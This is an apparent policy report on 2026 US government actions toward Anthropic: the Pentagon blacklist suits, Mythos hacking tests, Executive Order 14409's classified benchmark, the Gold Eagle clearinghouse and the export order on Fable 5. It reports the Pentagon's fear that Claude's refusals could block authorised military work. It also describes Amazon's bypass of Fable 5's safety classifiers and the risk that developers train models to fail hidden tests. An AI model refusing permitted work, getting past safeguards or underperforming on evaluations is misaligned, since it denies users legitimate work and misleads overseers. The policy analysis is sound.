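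On 4 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously applied to foreign companies suspected of helping spies. He issued two notices under different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March. She found that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising the department's contracting position in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). She also found that the department had not shown that the company's restrictions might lead to sabotage. In August she ruled for Anthropic again, holding that neither the Constitution nor the statute allowed sweeping penalties based mainly on the company's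 criticism of the administration (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, instead sided with the Pentagon on the other designation. On 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced Glasswing, the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that whether the law applies depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon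 could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use the restrictions it builds into Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. It argues that the majority extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to cover every government contractor. The objection has some force for cyber capabilities, because other developers also train their models to refuse some hacking requests, and a department that wanted those requests fulfilled could describe the refusals in the same way. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the rehearing, since it had reversed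 rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

MeriTalk reported in April that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its contracts and stop contractors from using Claude in their work for it, but other agencies could still use the company's products. The September ruling did not change this. The law therefore did not prevent CISA from using Mythos Preview, but CISA had no access, while the NSA did despite being part of the department that had imposed the ban. The NSA may have used Glasswing's free credits and needed no new contract, but neither side has explained the arrangement.

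The Pentagon's position was slightly less contradictory than it looks, because a refusal by Claude could do more harm to a commander who depends on it in an operation than to an analyst scanning code with Mythos, who can try another tool. But Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the government had also argued in court that Anthropic might manipulate its models to undermine the military's use of classified systems. That argument is hard to reconcile with letting an Anthropic model probe highly sensitive government systems, as intelligence agencies had reportedly done by June.

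### The claims about classified systems

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and that this took only hours. He attributed the account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. The remark spread online as news that an AI had breached the NSA.

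The wider claim was wrong because the intrusion was part of an authorised exercise, as IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* explains. Warner had raised it to argue for faster testing of models before release. Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, had quoted Warner and then complained that people were repeating the line without its context. Even so, *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026) later said Warner made the remark at an Intelligence Committee hearing, and included a line saying the breach had prompted the government to shut the model down.

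On 23 June, an unnamed official gave a more careful account in Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), confirming that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had run tests through Glasswing. The official said the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. If so, Warner's phrase "broke into" may overstate what the model did.

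None of these accounts comes from a named person who took part in the tests. Warner was repeating what Rudd had told him, and the *Associated Press* did not say how its source knew. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The reports also omit details needed to judge the result, such as whether the testers gave the model source code or a starting point inside the network, and how much human experts helped. The claim that Mythos quickly found flaws in sensitive systems has fairly good support, since a senator and an official both gave versions of it, but only one second-hand sentence supports the claim that it took over almost all of those systems.

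The NSA may not have kept the model for long. In June, after the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had lost access to Mythos in the dispute. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) relayed that report. If the *Times* is right, the Commerce Department's dispute with Anthropic disrupted the NSA's defensive work.

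### CISA starts to use the model

By early July, CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which runs security assessments and hacking exercises across government, was using Mythos to scan government code for bugs, according to three unnamed people cited in Reuters' *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). Two of them said the audits had already found a large number of vulnerabilities. Reuters could not establish how much code the team had covered or how serious the bugs were, so it is unclear how much safer the audits made government systems.

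The work fits CISA's mandate well because CISA can order civilian agencies to fix what it finds. It also gave CISA direct experience of what the model can and can't do, which the agency lacked in April. But scanning government code does not help a water utility unless the utility runs the same software or CISA uses what it has learned to advise operators.

### The NSA as collector, judge and customer

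The NSA's position is harder to defend. Its director, Rudd, is in charge of collecting foreign signals intelligence, protecting classified and military networks, and leading Cyber Command. Before his confirmation, he told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) that he considered these roles equally important and interconnected. A flaw in a common email server might let the staff who collect intelligence read a foreign ministry's messages, while the staff who protect networks need the same flaw patched on American machines.

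In June, Executive Order 14409 also made him responsible for deciding which AI models count as covered frontier models. By then, his agency had been using Claude Mythos Preview, one of the models most likely to qualify, for about two months.

These interests could distort his judgement in either direction. A company that scans popular software with a model like Mythos may find and fix a vulnerability that the NSA is using. If the NSA wanted to protect such vulnerabilities, it would have a reason to rate these models as dangerous, since a high rating supports limiting access to a few organizations, including the NSA. If it were a satisfied customer, it might instead play down the danger to avoid delaying a useful supplier. None of the reports on Mythos shows that the NSA did either, but with a classified benchmark, outsiders would have trouble noticing.

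There is still a good argument for involving the NSA, because people who break into well-defended networks for a living can judge a model's attacks better than people who have only read about them. The agency also does public defensive work. In October its AI security centre joined NIST's testing centre and others in advising organisations on how to handle AI-related incidents, according to the NSA (2026). The conflict of interest is therefore a better reason to get a second opinion than to exclude the agency. CISA, which the director must consult, could have offered little in April beyond what Anthropic had told it, but by July it had its own findings.

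### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The government already has a procedure for part of this conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which decides whether to tell a software maker about a flaw the government has found or keep it secret for offensive use. "Equities" means the competing interests of the agencies involved. The NSA does not always favour secrecy. Healey and Daniel (2026) note in *After the Flood* that the agency's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to disclose them.

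The White House published the charter for the process in 2017. An agency submits a flaw if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. A board with members from intelligence and defence agencies and from civilian departments such as Commerce and Homeland Security then reviews it. They consider how widely people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and how much intelligence it could yield. The NSA administers the process as the board's secretariat and also has a large stake in it.

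The charter predates models that can do this work and has no separate category for flaws found by AI. Coverage depends on whether the government discovered the flaw and whether the flaw is public, regardless of the tool used. On a plain reading, the process covers a zero-day that the NSA finds with Mythos in a commercial product, but not one that Microsoft finds with Mythos, because Microsoft is a private company and can simply fix it.

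The charter excludes flaws caused by misconfiguration, which may account for some of what Mythos found on classified networks. It also recognises that agreements with private partners can limit what the government discloses, but the terms on which Anthropic gave the NSA access are not public. The NSA has not said whether it submitted any of the model's findings to the process. Executive Order 14409 has since led to Gold Eagle, a separate clearinghouse for AI-discovered flaws. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes it as a voluntary collaboration with industry to get the flaws fixed.

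Healey and Daniel argue that a large number of AI-discovered flaws requires changes to the process, and Glasswing's results support this. Its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. If agencies found as many and the board spent ten minutes on each, it would need more than 40 working weeks to review them all.

AI also gives the board a much stronger reason to disclose some flaws. Keeping a flaw secret makes most sense when nobody else is likely to find it. The 27-year-old OpenBSD bug would once have seemed safe to keep secret, since human reviewers had missed it for decades, but now anyone with a comparable model might find such a bug.

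## Executive Order 14409: a classified test and a voluntary review before release

Officials and Anthropic had worked out access to Mythos Preview case by case. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, was meant to replace that approach with a standing procedure. It provides for a classified test of hacking ability and invites developers to show the government any model that passes the test before they give it to other organisations. It also orders work on defending government systems and a clearinghouse for software flaws. Developers can decline to take part in any of this.

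### Drafting

In late April, ONCD held two meetings about the security concerns Mythos had raised, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of the AI models that federal, state and local governments use. The plan was narrower than the eventual order because it covered only models in government use, but stricter because it would have required the tests. Within days, CNN confirmed that the White House wanted a group of experts to advise on a possible review of new models (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, 2026). A White House spokesperson dismissed talk of executive orders as speculation.

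Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called off the signing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised him on AI, had reportedly objected. The earlier draft gave the government 90 days with a model, and the order Trump signed on 2 June gives it up to 30.

The cut from 90 days to 30 matters to developers because one that waited the full 90 days would risk launching a product that its rivals had overtaken. Before Mythos, AISI estimated that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 55% in 90 days and about 16% in 30. But the cut also gives testers two months less, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks.

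### Who builds the test and who judges the result

Section 3 of the order gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework for developers. The three are the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the Homeland Security Secretary (acting through CISA's director). They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary (through NIST's director), but could decide against their advice. On paper, the science adviser and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, therefore have less say than the Treasury, although Cairncross was reportedly among those who pushed for the order.

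A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One task might give the model a program with a known flaw, with one point for finding the flaw and another for building a working exploit. The threshold is the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Both the number of points available and the threshold are secret. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn little about why its model reached the threshold.

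It is not entirely clear which determination the NSA's director makes. Clause (a) requires the agencies to determine the threshold, and its next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the director. On a strict reading, he sets the threshold and someone else can compare each model's score with it. On the usual reading, which Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* follows, he also decides on individual models. The difference would matter in a borderline case, because a model's score can change from run to run and with the tools testers give it.

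The director must consult certain officials before he decides, but the order does not require him to consult NIST's director or the Treasury Secretary. CAISI therefore has no guaranteed say in the determination, despite its experience testing such models.

The order gives no reason for choosing the NSA. One plausible reason is that a good test of hacking ability may use flaws and techniques that only an intelligence agency knows. Giving such agencies a role also had support in Congress. In May Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for them not to have early access to models useful for hacking and cyberdefence, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). But he also wanted a role for the Commerce Department, and early access is much less than the power to decide which models count as covered.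 The NSA could receive models early while NIST made that decision.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued on 5 June, makes the director's position more awkward. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff without delay. The director therefore has to assess how dangerous a model is while his own agency is under instructions to obtain it quickly.

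### What the bar on licensing means

The bar on mandatory licensing in Section 3(c) applies only to what is "in this section", so it limits only how Section 3 can be read. An official cannot cite Section 3 to require a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

The bar does not affect agencies' existing authority under other laws, which Section 5(a) preserves. That authority includes the Commerce Department's export-control powers, which the department used against Anthropic that same month. Officials can also still ask for restraint, as two White House offices did with GPT-5.6 before the framework existed. A developer that fears an export-control order may feel it has little choice about a voluntary review. It can still legally refuse, but the bar protects it only from a formal licensing scheme under this section, and a president can amend an executive order at any time.

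### A model goes through the process

Under clause (b)(i), a developer can engage "the Federal Government" to find out whether its model is covered. The order does not specify which office the developer should approach, at what stage of development it should do so, or whether it should provide the ordinary version of the model or one without safeguards.

The agencies run the benchmark, and on 10 September the NSA's director determines that the model passes the threshold. Passing means only that the model is capable at hacking. The order sets no deadline for this determination. If it took until November, the developer could either wait or lawfully release the model before then.

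Under clause (b)(ii), the developer then gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". If the access lasts the full 30 days, partners get the model on 10 October, but one week would also satisfy the order. The clause calls for appropriate conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, and leaves the details to the framework. The conditions on use may be the most important for a developer, because they could determine whether the NSA may only test the model during that period or also use it in operations.

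Meanwhile, the developer and the government choose the partners together under clause (b)(iii). The developer might propose 40 banks, software companies and utilities, while officials want to add a pipeline operator and drop a foreign-owned bank. Under the order, the selection is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but there are no criteria for choosing individual organisations and no procedure for settling a disagreement. The developer could presumably insist on its own list, since the process is voluntary, but it might not want to.

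The partners start work on 10 October, and Section 3 provides for nothing after that. The 30 days end when partners get access, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no minimum time for partners to find and fix flaws, so the developer could open the model to everyone on 11 October and leave them a single day. Microsoft had Mythos Preview for weeks and still found bugs faster than it could patch them. The order also doesn't cover updates, so the developer would have no guidance in Section 3 on whether to start again if it released a much stronger version in December.

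If government testers find in the third week that the model can break into a well-defended network without human help, the order attaches no consequence to the finding. It does not require the developer to fix anything, submit to a second test or delay the release.

The order does not define a bad result. The benchmark measures capability, and the only consequence of a high score is that the model becomes covered. Two models with the same score get the same designation, even if one has strong safeguards and the other has almost none and would be much more dangerous to release. Officials who wanted to stop that release would have to persuade the developer or find authority in another law.

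The advantage of this silence is that a developer is more likely to submit a model if a bad result cannot automatically block its release. But the outcome then depends on private conversations between the developer and officials. They might work well, but Congress and the public would have trouble finding out whether they did.

### CISA's duties

Section 2 of the order covers the defence of existing systems, and most of its deadlines fell on 2 July. CISA had to issue binding operational directives and other guidance to speed up the defence of civilian federal networks, expand programmes that offer AI-enabled defensive tools, and help state and local authorities and infrastructure operators get such tools.

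The tools were to include covered frontier models where appropriate, but CISA's deadline came a month before the deadline for the test that would identify those models. CISA was only starting to use Mythos around then.

CISA has a recent directive on patching, BOD 26-04. According to a summary of a CISA notice on thenote.app, it requires civilian agencies to prioritise flaws that attackers are known to exploit, especially those that give complete control of a system, and to check for signs of a break-in before patching. That fits the first of CISA's tasks, but the summary is weak evidence and does not connect the directive with the order.

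Funding is another weak point because the order relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The order does tell the Office of Management and Budget to look for existing grant money to pay for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities.

### Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse

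The clearinghouse is further along. The order required the Treasury to form it within 30 days, in consultation with ONCD, the NSA and CISA, and the White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late.

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse addresses the problem of duplicate and false reports of software flaws. Suppose three companies run similar models on the same open-source library and each finds the same missing length check. The volunteer who maintains the library receives three reports of one flaw, perhaps mixed with a dozen false alarms. A clearinghouse can merge the duplicates, confirm that the flaw is real, rank it against others and help distribute the patch. It can also tell a fourth company that someone has already scanned that code. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that a senior official told reporters industry and government engineers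 would sort and fix the flaws together. The White House declined to name the companies involved.

In August CISA and the Treasury released software for the first part of this work. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), the software collects vulnerability reports, validates them and removes duplicates. Qualifying reports then become cases in VINCE, CISA's existing platform for coordinated disclosure, in which a software maker can prepare a fix before the details become public. CISA described Gold Eagle as an additional reporting channel that would not replace the work companies already do.

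The link with VINCE answered one of the questions left open at the launch. In July, SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not explained how the clearinghouse would fit with CISA's programmes, which agency would run it day to day, or how it would protect sensitive data. By September the law firm Wiley was describing the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as joint managers, which still doesn't identify who is responsible when something goes wrong.

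Data protection is a serious concern because a list of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be very valuable to an attacker. Companies also have legal worries. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* noted that the main protections for companies that share cyber threat information, under a 2015 statute, then ran only until 30 September 2026. Because participation is voluntary, a company that distrusts the system can withhold its findings, and GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* treats companies' trust as the condition for success.

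The White House (2026) promised patching at a speed and scale "never seen before" and said Gold Eagle had already begun receiving reports of flaws, but did not say how many. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That more modest hope is reasonable, because sorting reports saves maintainers time. But Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw, and somebody still has to write and install each patch.

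### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been finished by its 1 August deadline. The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

The next day officials went through the document with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, called it the "current draft" and was unsure whether the text was final. "Complete" may have meant ready to show to companies. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements after the meeting.

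Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would share details only with participating companies (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). Companies not invited to the meeting knew nothing about the framework's contents. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished. In the later dispute over a records request from the Protect Democracy Project, the administration continued to withhold key documents.

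People familiar with the matter told *Politico* that the government's vetting would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper models, as Semafor noted. The White House also told developers in August that the testing programme would exclude open-weight models, according to Defense One.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, although an early look would help most with these because nobody can withdraw them after release. An American company could therefore release a very capable open-weight model without giving the government or infrastructure operators any time to prepare. The practical argument for the exclusion is that the framework depends on a developer's control over who can use its model, and the developer gives up that control when it publishes the weights. CAISI can also test such a model after release, as it did with DeepSeek's. Before publication, however,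 an open-weight developer can restrict access as easily as OpenAI can.

### How much should be secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks. A developer that saw them in advance could train its model to solve them and get a misleadingly high score, or train it to fail them and keep the model out of the framework. Some tasks may also rely on flaws that software makers have not yet patched, and publishing those tasks would help attackers.

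The case for keeping the threshold secret is weaker. Knowing the threshold might help a developer keep a model's score just below it, or help a thief choose which model to steal. But developers need some idea of the threshold to plan a release, and Axios found that companies wanted early clarity about which models were likely to be covered. If the threshold is secret, outsiders also cannot tell whether the NSA applies the same standard to every company.

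The government could meet much of this need with a general description. It could announce, for example, that the framework covers models that reliably complete hacking tasks of a certain length, and keep the tasks themselves secret. AISI already publishes estimates of this kind. The government would have to update a public threshold as models improved. Developers would argue about where to set it, which they can't do properly while it is secret.

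Secrecy is hardest to justify for the framework itself. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the rules on confidentiality, intellectual property, nondisclosure and partner selection. The White House official answered that the government doesn't have to broadcast everything that is unclassified. The order does not require the government to publish the rules, but that is not a reason to withhold them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". Lawmakers were also attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", according to Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

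Semafor partly defended the White House. It accepted that secret tests do not inspire confidence and that nobody approves drugs or cars that way, but argued that private companies know much more about AI safety than the government does and that nobody can yet certify a model as safe. It said the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities, and a government would want to keep that head start private.

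If that is right, it explains much of the secrecy, but it also means the public shouldn't take the review as evidence that a model is safe. AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* similarly argues that the leaked details do not seem to address many core concerns about AI safety. The government could keep its intelligence work secret and still publish the procedure, including who receives a model and what they may do with it.

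### Who gets early access

An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that officials could use partner selection against firms they dislike. They could leave a security firm off the list, in which case it would start looking for flaws weeks after its competitors and might lose customers to them. They could also object to every partner proposed by a developer on bad terms with the administration, which would delay the developer's release if it wanted to stay in the process.

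Smaller AI labs have a similar complaint about the whole framework. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that critics warn that until the rules are public, Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI.

There is no public evidence that officials have used partner selection in this way. The developer also has to agree to the list, and it can leave the process if officials behave unreasonably. The fear is still plausible, because a federal judge had already found that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for criticising it in the press, and the order gives a rejected company no criteria to cite and no right it can enforce in court.

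Published criteria would help with this without revealing anything about the tests. The case for publishing the partners' names is less clear, because a list of everyone with access to a dangerous model would show thieves where to look for it. Giving the names to congressional committees might be enough. Foreign governments would want to know the criteria too. In August it was unclear whether any of them could qualify as partners. The EU declined to comment to Axios, and the UK did not respond.

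### The NSA's wish for "all the models"

After the August meeting, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland that his agency wanted "access to all the models" and would use it. He described many conversations with frontier developers but did not name the developers or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving one to test the security of classified networks.

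Kosiba wants the NSA to have every model and to keep using them, which goes well beyond the order. Section 3 offers the government access to models that pass a threshold for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees. An agency that wants more than this is mainly a customer, and it can seek access through ordinary contracts. But a developer may find it hard to tell whether NSA officials have come to assess its model or to acquire it.

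The NSA's use of Mythos illustrates the conflict between judging a model and wanting to use it. Current and former officials told the *New York Times* that the agency was using versions of the model experimentally to test the defences of American military networks, and evaluating how well it could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The ability to find such weaknesses makes a model valuable to the NSA, but would also make its release dangerous. Kosiba said that people would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. Such checks address the risk of unlawful surveillance but not the conflict.

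It is not clear that the framework has ever operated as designed. Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the pre-release programme was fully running or that any company had submitted a model through it. Developers had already shared unreleased models with the government. Google, for instance, said on 21 July that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available ahead of release. But that was before the framework was complete, so it shows that companies will cooperate, not that they are using the new procedure.

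The administration has been more open about a separate voluntary accord on companies' internal controls. On 3 December the White House named the six companies that had met officials to discuss it: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also published deadlines, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to have its own staff and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments do not specify what the government does with a model that its own testers find dangerous.

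## The export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Executive Order 14409 provided for a voluntary review and barred licensing. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used a different law to require Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down for everyone that evening. Other agencies had asked developers for access or restraint, but this order carried criminal penalties.

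The order lasted 18 days, from 12 June until the department lifted it on 30 June. The public went without Fable 5 for 19 days, because Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Published counts of the order's length differ by a day. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) counts 18 days, and *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) counts 19.

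### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

The government knew the release was coming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of hacking help. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, while another told Axios only that it had not objected. The Axios account is safer to rely on because no law required the government's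 approval.

On Thursday Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House. Amazon was responding to a request for feedback, according to a person familiar with its discussions cited in the same article. At least five other companies called officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

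Before issuing the order, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had three calls on Friday with officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and argued that the bypass was too specific to justify withdrawing the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that on a 1 p.m. call the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down, without any details of the threat. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

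The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A user's IP address may suggest where she is, but it doesn't show her nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company could comply only by cutting off everyone's access.

Lutnick seems to have wanted that result. Amodei called him that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If the official is right, the department used its power over exports to take the models away from Americans too.

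### How export law can reach a model on a server

American export law covers information as well as goods. A company that needs a licence to ship a turbine abroad may also need one to email the turbine's design there. It may even need one to show the design to a Brazilian engineer on a work visa in Ohio, because the law treats this as an export to Brazil, known as a "deemed export". The rule applies only to foreign persons, a category that excludes US citizens and permanent residents.

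Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick cited. One of them, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

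The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, concerns foreign military intelligence. It lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if the bureau sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The bureau does this in a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect without public comment. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

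Lutnick's order reached far beyond adversary countries. It would have stopped an accountant in Toronto from using Fable to check a spreadsheet. Mayer Brown calls the worldwide reach unprecedented but accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the fear some factual basis. The department could argue that a Chinese service might open an account through an allied country. Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, so a ban limited to those countries would have changed little.

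It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. When the accountant in Toronto types a question, the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the server, and only the text of the answer crosses the border. The department could therefore claim to be controlling the weights, the answers or access itself.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the model weights fit export-control law best because they are the actual technology. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would mostly affect foreign employees who work with them directly, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

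Some of the models' answers might also count as technology, which the regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A working exploit, for example, might qualify if it helped someone build a controlled attack tool. Most answers are nothing like that, so to justify blocking all of them, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The two sides disputed this point. The letter also listed the models, not their answers, and did not specify which controlled items the models helped anyone make.

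That leaves access, but the department's past guidance weighed against controlling it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if no source code or technology changed hands. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use under export control, which suggests members thought existing law did not cover it.

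The department's best argument is that access to a model gives away some of its technology through distillation, in which a rival lab sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. The regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

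Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The department lifted the order a week later, while the suit was still pending. Rozenshtein thought the order was at least plausible on its face. But the department needed to control access if it wanted the models offline, and the case for controlling access looks weak.

### The evidence behind the order

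Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public account of Amazon's report. The researchers' prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first account, on 12 June, made the report sound milder than it was because it described only the discovery of minor, previously known flaws and did not mention exploit code.

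Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Three less capable ones, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but an outside expert reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask.

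Anthropic's explanation depends on how it sets its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests. They block clearly dangerous requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and also many that are probably harmless, because this safety margin makes a dangerous request less likely to get through. Anthropic argues that Amazon's technique got past the classifiers only for requests within this margin, not for clearly dangerous ones.

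Officials still had some reason to worry about Fable 5's safeguards. They were all that separated it from Mythos 5, and anyone who broke them completely would have had one of the most capable hacking models in existence. An administration official told Axios that other models were not comparable threats because they were less capable than Mythos. Anthropic's tests show that Amazon extracted nothing special, but they can't establish what a more determined attacker would have extracted. Testers spent thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, which is better evidence on that point but can't rule one out.

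Officials appear to have had little time to examine Amazon's findings, as the NSA had less than a day between Amazon's calls and Lutnick's letter. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that they had consulted the NSA about the findings and felt they had "proof". eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* goes further and reports that the NSA concluded that users could remove the safeguards. Neither account describes what the NSA did or says whether it ran the model itself.

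CAISI's role before the order is less clear. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). His testimony doesn't establish that CAISI assessed the jailbreak before 12 June, and the government has published no such assessment.

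Cairncross, the head of ONCD, joined the calls and pressed for withdrawal. There is no public evidence that his office, CISA or OSTP tested the models, or that CISA or OSTP advised on the order. Kessler said there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter.

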